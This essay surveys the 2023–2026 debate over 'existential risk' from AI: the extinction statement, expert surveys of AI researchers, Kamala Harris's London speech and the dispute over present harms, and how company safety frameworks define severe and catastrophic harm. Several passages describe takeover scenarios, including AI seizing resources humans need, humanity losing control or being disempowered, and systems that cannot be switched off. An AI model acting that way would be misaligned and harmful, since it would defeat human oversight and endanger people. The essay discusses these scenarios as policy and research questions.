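The statement does not explain how AI would kill anyone, and critics immediately objected to that. The AI researcher Andrew Ng replied in a public letter, *Existential Risk?*, that he did not understand the concern, although he respected some of the scientists who had signed. He asked for a conversation about realistic risks. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* went further and called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. According to the essay, even a superintelligent system would face physical limits, and researchers would have several chances to stop it.

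The Center deliberately left out how AI might cause extinction because its signatories disagreed about it, but Hendrycks described several possibilities in an email to CBS the next day. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) summarizes his examples: engineered diseases deadlier than natural ones, global misinformation, and a dependence on AI so deep that people could no longer simply switch it off. The Center published a long paper on catastrophic risks from AI within weeks.

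In a 2015 blog post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Altman had already described one way AI could cause human extinction. An AI might not care about people either way, but it might wipe us out while pursuing some other goal, because most goals could make use of resources that people are using. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who signed the statement, compared this in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) to what people have done to other species. Humans outcompeted many animals for resources, mostly without meaning to exterminate them, and AI systems could do the same to us.

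Some of these replies explain extinction better than others. Misinformation and dependence could lead to a catastrophe, but they don't explain how everyone would die, and even an engineered plague might miss the farmers and submarine crews whom Neel Nanda had in mind. The argument from resources does account for everyone, but only if AI systems become powerful enough to take what they want and don't care about the people in the way. Most of the disagreement is about whether that will ever happen. The question was still current in September 2026, when Axios published an explainer titled *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026).

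A different objection comes from people who take the danger seriously. AI systems might seize control of the world and leave many people alive, so "extinction" would be the wrong word for what they fear. Keeping humanity alive would take only a tiny share of the solar system's resources, so an AI that controlled them might do it if it cared even slightly about people. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, estimated the two risks separately in an April 2023 blog post, *My views on “doom”*. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11 percent. On those figures, a takeover is about as likely as not to spare most of humanity, and the 11 percent includes outcomes in which some people survive. His wording was similar in 2026, when *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers,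 2026) quoted him on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

One reply is that disempowerment may lead to extinction anyway. A contributor to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) expects that humanity could lose all its power and then die out, either quickly, through a rogue AI, or gradually, as AI systems displace people from the economy and politics. That may be right, but a person can accept that humanity could lose its power without accepting that extinction would follow.

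A simpler reply is that the statement contains no probability. Someone who puts extinction at 1 percent and a bloodless takeover at 20 percent can sign it honestly, because a 1 percent chance that everyone dies is surely worth a global effort to reduce. The objection is stronger against people who use the statement as evidence that hundreds of experts *expect* extinction, or worry about it more than any other outcome. Bengio, at least, accepted different wording in September 2024, when he and other leading scientists signed a letter warning that "loss of human control or malicious use" could lead to "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" (Fortune, 2024).

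### What AI Impacts asked

People who wanted a numerical estimate of the risk usually took it from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that began polling AI researchers in 2016. For its October 2023 survey, the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in any of six leading venues the year before. About 15 percent, or 2,778 people, replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results.

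Each respondent received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause and the deadline.

| Cause and deadline in the question | Year | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| "future AI advances" | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
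| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. A median of 5 percent means that half the respondents put the chance at 5 percent or more, not that 5 percent of researchers expect the end of humanity.

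Of the first two questions, the one about control should have drawn the lower answers, since human inability to control AI is only one way AI could cause a disaster. Another is a dictator with an obedient AI. But the control question's median was twice as high. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, called this weird in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. No individual was inconsistent, because nobody saw both questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) offered two explanations, chance and the "representativeness heuristic", which is the habit of judging how likely a story is by how well it matches a mental picture. A detail such as "human inability to control" AI makes a story easier to picture but less probable.

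In 2022, chance could reasonably explain the gap between the two means. The gap was 4.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.7, so two random groups with the same opinions might well have differed by that much. In 2023 the gap was smaller, at 3.2 points, but the groups were so much larger that the standard error fell to about 1.2. Chance would produce a gap that size less than once in a hundred surveys, so the wording is the more likely cause. The doubled median exaggerates the effect, however, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and a small shift of opinion can move the median straight from 5 to 10.

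Every respondent also got a fourth question, which asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome again received a median of 5 percent, but a mean of only 9. If the assumption had any effect, it should have raised the answers. Perhaps having to leave room for four other outcomes lowered them.

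Wording changed other forecasts even more. As a group, the researchers gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047. When asked about every *occupation*, they gave even odds by 2116, although an occupation is presumably made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of almost 70 years. They cite an even larger effect in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, where college graduates gave estimates of the existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between 5 percent and 1 in 20 million. The group with the lower estimates had first seen examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X".

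Grace doubts that her respondents' 5 percent stands for a far smaller estimate. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, she points out that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than the others', though they had presumably met other examples of rare events by then.

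#### Objections to the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and refused to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought that almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. He would rather fund careful analysis of each risk than collect guesses from people who don't have to justify them. The assumption he objected to is in the fourth question but not in the three in the table.

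Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without naming a mechanism, as Ng had objected to the statement. More detail might not have produced the result he wanted, because the one question that came close to naming a mechanism drew the higher answers.

Other critics suspected that worried people had been more willing to reply, or that money from effective altruist funders had shaped the questions. The first suspicion can be tested. AI Impacts' invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for taking part, and 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median estimate of 5 percent. This is good evidence that committed campaigners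 didn't create the headline figure, but we can't tell from it whether people like Dietterich, who didn't take part because they disliked the questions, would have lowered it.

The more serious problem with quoting the survey is that newspapers reported a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, when respondents were estimating the chance of extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace guessed that much of the probability on "extremely bad" outcomes referred to disasters as bad as human extinction. She later wrote in the FAQ that it was unclear how much of it meant literal extinction. There was some evidence that the share was low, she added, because several respondents had written in other outcomes. She had included disempowerment because she cared about anything that would effectively end humanity, and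 she warned that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

Writers on AI risk still shorten it to "extinction". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the 14.4 percent mean as an "extinction risk", then cautions a few lines later that "doom" may mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Writers do the same with "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of how likely AI is to end in disaster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* introduces a list of these estimates, including Hinton's 50 percent, as probabilities of human extinction, but its footnote defines "p(doom)" by "existentially catastrophic outcomes".

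### Catastrophe and extinction as separate questions

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the "or" in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were specialists in the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They were asked about two outcomes, each defined by a number. A catastrophe was an event that killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. The table gives the median forecasts for the years up to 2100.

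| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9.05% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The specialists put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI at 12 percent and the chance of extinction at 3 percent, and a journalist could truthfully report either figure as the view of AI experts. They thought catastrophe four times as likely as extinction, while the superforecasters thought it nearly six times as likely. The two groups' estimates were also far apart, and months of argument, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, did little to narrow the gap.

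The tournament's questions are clearly defined by deaths, but they exclude the case that Christiano worried about. If AI systems took permanent control and killed nobody, the answer to both questions would be no, while the same event would count in full in the AI Impacts survey. So the specialists' 3 percent and the researchers' 5 percent are estimates of different things, and they also come from different respondents and use different deadlines.

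Both sets of forecasts are now dated. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in a top mathematics journal, but it took about three. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but the results were still unpublished by March 2026, according to *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a Manifold page where people bet on the results.

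Newer surveys differ too much in method to show a trend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard a version of the AI Impacts question before the discussion began, and the mean answer was 50.5 percent. But the audience had chosen to attend, the question included a remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded", and people picked from ranges instead of writing a number. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, which might explain some of the spread in their estimates.

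Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked thousands of AI researchers to describe their worries in their own words instead of giving probabilities. It sorted the replies by hand and concluded that their concerns were "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction suggests. The survey was about 50 percent larger than the 2023 survey, but only 4 percent of the people invited took part, according to AI Impacts. Its result is also compatible with the 5 percent estimate, because a person can think mostly about misinformation and still, if asked, give extinction a one-in-twenty chance.

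In a survey reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In the 2023 survey, 35 percent said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent preferred faster progress. The two surveys asked different questions, but the gap between the results is large enough to suggest that opinion has moved.

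### Whether the word suited the companies

It was odd for executives to announce that their own product might end humanity, and some critics concluded that they had something to gain. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with the American cigarette makers who met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies found a better method in talking about enormous future dangers, which made present ones look small and let the companies argue that only they could keep such powerful systems under control. Van Erven similarly called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen".

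Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly about timing. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 discussed proven harms of AI and did not mention the collapse of society. In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, executives began to warn of catastrophe. None of those who signed the March letter then paused, and Musk founded an AI company, xAI, that July. Von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had accepted in the United States. Kayser-Bril adds that she pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months later.

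Some of this account is inaccurate. Kayser-Bril attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Center for AI Safety wrote it and showed it first to a few well-known experts such as Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely. It reached the labs only after that, and some employees there signed it, as Roose reported at the time. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, with added duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission did not propose its main package of delays and simplifications until November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

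The Center had a tie to the industry, though. Hendrycks became xAI's safety adviser in the same year, according to Time's *Dan Hendrycks*.

Altman's record can support either side. In May 2023 he told the Senate that the government should intervene, and he backed licenses for the makers of the largest models. Companies that fear regulation seldom ask for it, but a license is easier for a rich company to obtain than for a new competitor. Still, in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he had written about AI wiping people out, so he did not invent the worry to protect its products. Meta had as much reason as its rivals to welcome a distraction from present harms, but its leaders refused to sign the statement.

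Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked than that they planned it together. This weaker claim is plausible, and even if it is true, the executives could be sincere and the danger real. We can infer little from it about the people who wrote the statement. A week after publishing the statement, the Center publicly supported proposals from the AI ethics community, including one from the AI Now Institute to make developers legally liable for the harm their systems do, from copyright infringement to chemical weapons.

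## Kamala Harris's London speech and the dispute over present harms, 2023–2025

On November 1, 2023, five months after the extinction statement, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a short speech at the American embassy in London. She was in Britain for Rishi Sunak's AI summit at Bletchley Park, which opened the same day. Researchers who study discrimination and surveillance had complained all year that warnings of extinction drew attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. Harris accepted the warnings, but she used the word "existential" both for the dangers they described and for the harms those people were already suffering.

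### What Harris said

According to the White House transcript, Harris began with cyberattacks on a new scale and AI-formulated bioweapons that "could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often call these the "existential threats of AI" because they could endanger "the very existence of humanity". She agreed that they demand global action, but said other threats were already causing harm and "to many people, also feel existential".

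She gave four examples. If a faulty algorithm removes an old man from his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and about democracy when a flood of AI-made falsehoods leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction.

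Even Harris's first use of "existential" was looser than the philosophers' definitions. A weapon that killed millions would leave nearly all of humanity alive, and a cyberattack seems even less likely to kill everyone. She didn't mention superintelligence or loss of control, the risks that worried Geoffrey Hinton.

Harris's four questions are about threats to a person's life or to an institution in its present form. People use "existential" this way when they call a new competitor an existential threat to a company, and nobody takes them to mean the end of the world. The words "for him" and "for democracy" make this sense clear. But Harris first described her examples as threats that *feel* existential, and then asked whether they *are* existential.

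Bostrom's 2002 grid, which sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly, shows how the two senses are related. At their worst, the harms to Harris's three individuals belong in its box for personal, terminal risks, along with death and a lifetime in prison. Her second sense depends only on how badly the victim is affected. Her example of democracy is closer to Bostrom's use than it looks, because a permanent, worldwide tyranny could also be existential in his sense, though Harris did not claim that disinformation would lead to one.

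### What the speech was for

In a background note to reporters, reproduced in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023), a White House official said that many people in the debate wanted governments to focus overwhelmingly on catastrophic threats. The official said Harris was using her visit to argue for action on harms "happening here and now" too, and had often asked "existential to whom?" The official explained that question more carefully than Harris did in her speech, saying that catastrophic risks are existential to humanity, while present harms "can feel existential to individuals".

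The note listed three goals for the speech, starting with a definition of AI safety, followed by a vision for AI in the public interest and an account of American policy. Harris wanted safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable. That sentence sorts dangers by whom they threaten, without using the word "existential".

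Harris's policies addressed both catastrophic risks and present harms. Under an order that President Biden had signed two days earlier, AI developers would have to give the government the results of their safety tests, and officials would set up a program for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. She also announced a US AI Safety Institute.

Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action* (2023) reported complaints from executives and lawmakers in Britain that Washington was trying to overshadow Sunak's summit. Harris had invited research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. British officials denied any concern, and Sunak told her that evening that her speech had been "incredibly significant". The complaint had some basis, since the background note said that she would "re-assert US global leadership on AI". But a wish to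 lead doesn't explain why she chose these examples, which critics of the extinction warnings had been using for months.

### Where the argument came from

The pause letter of March 2023 cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days the four distanced themselves from the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Their position, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, was that the harms are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They did not call these harms existential.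 Their complaint was about responsibility as much as timing, since a story about a powerful digital mind can leave out the company that built it.

Hinton introduced the word "existential" into the dispute in May when, after leaving Google, he told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google employee, responded in a Fast Company interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She found it stunning that anyone could say this about harms that fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs, and said she heard it as "Those aren't existential to me." Her objection anticipated Harris's question, "existential to whom?", by about six months. In another interview, quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*,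 she argued that waiting for a threat to "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that harm to everyone else does not matter until then.

Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, told Fortune (2023) she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out while he held power at the company, especially after Gebru's ouster in 2020. His conduct at Google has no bearing on whether AI might escape human control. Whittaker's objection to Hinton's word choice is harder to dismiss, because he had used "existentially" to rank other people's concerns below his own.

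Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, went further and redefined existential risk. Her book *Unmasking AI* came out the day before Harris spoke. "When I think of x-risk, I think of the people being harmed now," Buolamwini (2023) wrote in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an excerpt from the book. She meant the risk of being "excoded", her word for what happens when, for example, an algorithm denies someone a transplant, a loan, a job interview or a home. She drew on the sociologist Johan Galtung's idea of structural violence, in which institutions harm people by keeping them from meeting their basic needs. "AI systems can kill us slowly," she concluded. She did not believe that superintelligent AI posed an existential risk, though she supported a ban on autonomous weapons.

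Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, took up Harris's words at Bletchley the next day. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) asked "safety for whom?" and cited the vice president as having said that the risks of losing health coverage or being falsely imprisoned because of AI "are existential". Harris had posed this as a question about one man and one family, but Kak reported it as a statement and left out the words "feel" and "for him". Kak's main subject, though, was the concentration of power in a handful of companies, which fits neither sense of "existential" very well.

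### What the wider sense gained and lost

Harris gave examples of individual people harmed by AI, which a warning about extinction can't yet do. Almost anyone can imagine losing a health plan, as a person in one of her examples did. In the study *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, stories with identifiable victims raised concern about AI more than statistical ones did. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction narratives have failed to produce lasting public mobilization, partly because people don't see their own lives reflected in them.

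The wider sense also gave the two sides something to agree on. Kak, one of the few civil society representatives at Bletchley, criticized how the summit had framed the subject, yet she could quote the American vice president in support. People worried about bioweapons had no reason to object, since Harris had called those threats profound.

If "existential" covers these harms too, it no longer indicates how many people a danger threatens or whether anyone could recover from it. An insurer can restore a health plan, and a court can free the young father, although it can't give him back the lost years. Appeals and lawsuits can also lead companies to fix a system before it harms more people. None of this is possible after extinction. A government still has to distinguish the dangers it can manage by trial and error from those it can't, and it will need another word for the second kind.

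Buolamwini might reply that a patient who dies without a transplant doesn't recover either. That is a good reason to care about the patient, but other patients can still benefit if the hospital corrects the algorithm. She also wrote that existing systems are "more dangerous than hypothetical 'sentient' AI systems because they are real". That is true of the harm done so far, but it is true of future harm only if the chance of a much larger disaster is tiny, which she evidently believes and Hinton doesn't.

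The word "existential" was already imprecise before Harris used it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) fault Buolamwini for moving between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without separating them. They found similar looseness on the other side of the debate, where Yoshua Bengio appeared to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" primarily for human extinction, which is clear but leaves out the permanent dystopias that Ord includes.

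Others thought neither side had asked Harris's question widely enough. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that both stories of utopia and doom and the usual list of immediate harms miss the situation of poorer countries. It cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predated large language models.

### The distraction hypothesis

Buolamwini also made a testable claim. She wrote that playing down existing harms because hypothetical ones are supposedly more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". This is a version of the distraction hypothesis, which holds that talk of existential risk from AI draws attention away from the harm AI does now. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, had already made the same complaint, calling such talk "fearmongering" and "not constructive".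 Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* had made it too, with examples of harm that included wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography.

"Attention" may mean what the public worries about, what newspapers print, what foundations fund or what legislators regulate. Extinction warnings could change any of these without changing the others.

Swoboda and colleagues set out in formal steps the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm. According to the argument, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the step about investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT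 explains that more simply, and more money could pay for work on both kinds of risk. They also note that many signatories of the extinction statement had no stake in an AI company. These replies show that critics had not proved the hypothesis, but not that it is false. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

#### Three experiments with headlines

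Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on individuals. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data.

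Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and the control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated the dangers in up to three ways: whether AI would or could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

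| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
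| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven ratings for immediate harms rose, whereas they should have fallen if existential headlines distracted people. Only one of the increases is statistically convincing. The seventh rating, for impact in the second experiment, fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, with a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

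The third experiment, which was larger, did not repeat that fall. Each of its 4,800 participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The unadjusted *p*-value for impact, 0.45, implies a standard error of about 0.15 points, so the true effect probably lies between −0.2 and +0.4. A small distraction remains possible, but a large one is unlikely. The article's title therefore slightly overstates the result. Its text more accurately reports no *consistent* evidence that existential narratives systematically distract people.

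Participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if existential harms could end humanity. Perhaps a ten-point scale can't capture so large a difference, or perhaps many people judge a harm as Harris did, by how badly it would hurt whoever suffered it.

Some people who worry about extinction thought the result settled the dispute. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concluded that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present problems.

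Her caution is justified, because the participants could give every danger a ten. An editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave out another story, and a foundation that funds work on it has less money for other dangers. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the dangers, which forces a choice, but they judged the hypothesis by the ratings. The participants also saw only five headlines in one sitting, which is little evidence about the effect of years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

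#### Budgets, laws and the press

There is less evidence on institutions. Funding for work on present harms continued in 2023. Harris announced in her speech that ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million to aims such as protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years. But nobody knows what these funders would have given if the public had never heard that AI might cause extinction.

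The Bletchley summit is better evidence for the critics, because time on its agenda was limited and its organizers chose one set of risks over another. Sunak said that existential risk was not something "people need to be losing sleep over right now", but he made catastrophic outcomes the focus of the summit because the consequences would be so serious. He had also put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety. Computer Weekly reported that the Trades Union Congress, Amnesty International and Mozilla were among the signatories of a letter protesting against the summit's agenda.

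The evidence from lawmaking is harder to interpret. Biden's order dealt with hospitals and discrimination as well as safety tests, and Kak praised its attention to competition. Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. So at least some legislators had heard the complaint and agreed.

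In 2025, the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* proposed a less direct mechanism. It argues that existential warnings make flawed products look all-powerful, which attracts investment and encourages a race with China, and that the warnings reduce the debate to whether AI should go faster or slower. Headline experiments could not detect these effects. The chapter relies mainly on statements by executives and officials, which make it a plausible account of who benefits from the warnings but don't show how policy would have differed without them.

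Hoes and Gilardi cite research that found existential themes in much of the alarmist press coverage of AI. Testing the hypothesis would also require showing whether those stories replaced reports on present harm, since they might as easily have replaced stories unrelated to AI.

### Whether "full spectrum" lasted

Other groups used similar wording at the time of the summit. The British Academy's *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* called for systems to deal with both immediate impacts and "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". A dozen organizations and individuals who attended asked governments to address "the full range of risks", in a statement the AI Now Institute published as *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. The signatories included the Algorithmic Justice League and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank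 that works on extreme risks.

The shared wording did not settle which risks should come first. The summit attendees' statement said governments should start by enforcing existing laws against existing harms, as groundwork for whatever came later. Someone who expects uncontrollable AI within a few years could accept the wording on the full range of risks and still reject that order.

Others made more substantial arguments for joining the agendas. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already suggested that present systems could worsen existential risks from other sources, so work on one would help with the other. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) listed beliefs that people in both camps tend to hold: that technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously, that governments need strong rules, and that design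 flaws become harder to fix with time. They also agreed with Harris that "safety" should not refer only to extinction, because that would imply that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people it affects. But they traced much of the dispute to a disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control, which the phrase "full spectrum" does not help resolve.

The compromise did not last long as official policy. Harris lost the presidential election in November 2024, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Within two years of her speech, both governments had also dropped "safety", a word Harris had wanted to broaden, from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the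 Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

Some advocates still hold the position without using the phrase. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the effects of automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously but objects when superintelligence gets outsized attention. The camps were still clearly far apart in October 2025, when Salvaggio (2025) described a conference on the dangers of artificial general intelligence in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*. He wrote that for a skeptic it was like attending a service of someone else's faith, though the people were friendly.

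## Severe harm and catastrophic risk in AI companies' safety frameworks, 2023–2026

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction. Within a year all three companies had published rules for handling the gravest risks of their own models. In these rules, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote about "catastrophic" risk and Google DeepMind about "severe" harm, rather than extinction.

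A company safety framework is a published policy that requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must add protections before releasing it, and sometimes before developing it further. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares 12 of these policies and finds conditions for halting development in eight. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union that now require them.

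Companies use the definition of harm mainly to decide which abilities to test for. They base safeguards on what a model can do, without waiting for it to cause deaths.

### Anthropic and OpenAI change places

Anthropic (2023) published the first framework in September 2023. It defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not happen without the model, such as "thousands of deaths" or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that some catastrophes could be much worse and excluded harm from broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part.

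OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". It added that this "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk". Unlike OpenAI's definition, Anthropic's gave a number of deaths and did not mention existential risk.

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had each moved close to the other's original position. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm", defined as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The new definition omitted existential risk, and its figures nearly matched Anthropic's old ones.

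Anthropic had dropped its figures for catastrophic harm. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used "catastrophic harm" throughout but did not define it in the glossary. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) again included a definition, describing catastrophic risk as the risk of the worst harms that advanced AI might do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic added that it was using the term in its plain meaning and would address legal definitions in separate documents.

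Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps that definition but lowers the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In February, the threshold concerned damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The July version covers weapons whose consequences would be comparable to the pandemic's or worse. Because COVID-19 killed millions of people, the new threshold is still far above the "thousands of deaths" of 2023.

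Anthropic weakened its commitments as it adopted a graver definition of risk. In 2023 it committed to pause scaling its models if its safety procedures fell behind. In 2026 it separated its own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following those recommendations alone. It argued that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. A policy's use of the word "existential" does not show that the policy is strict.

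### "Severe" without a number

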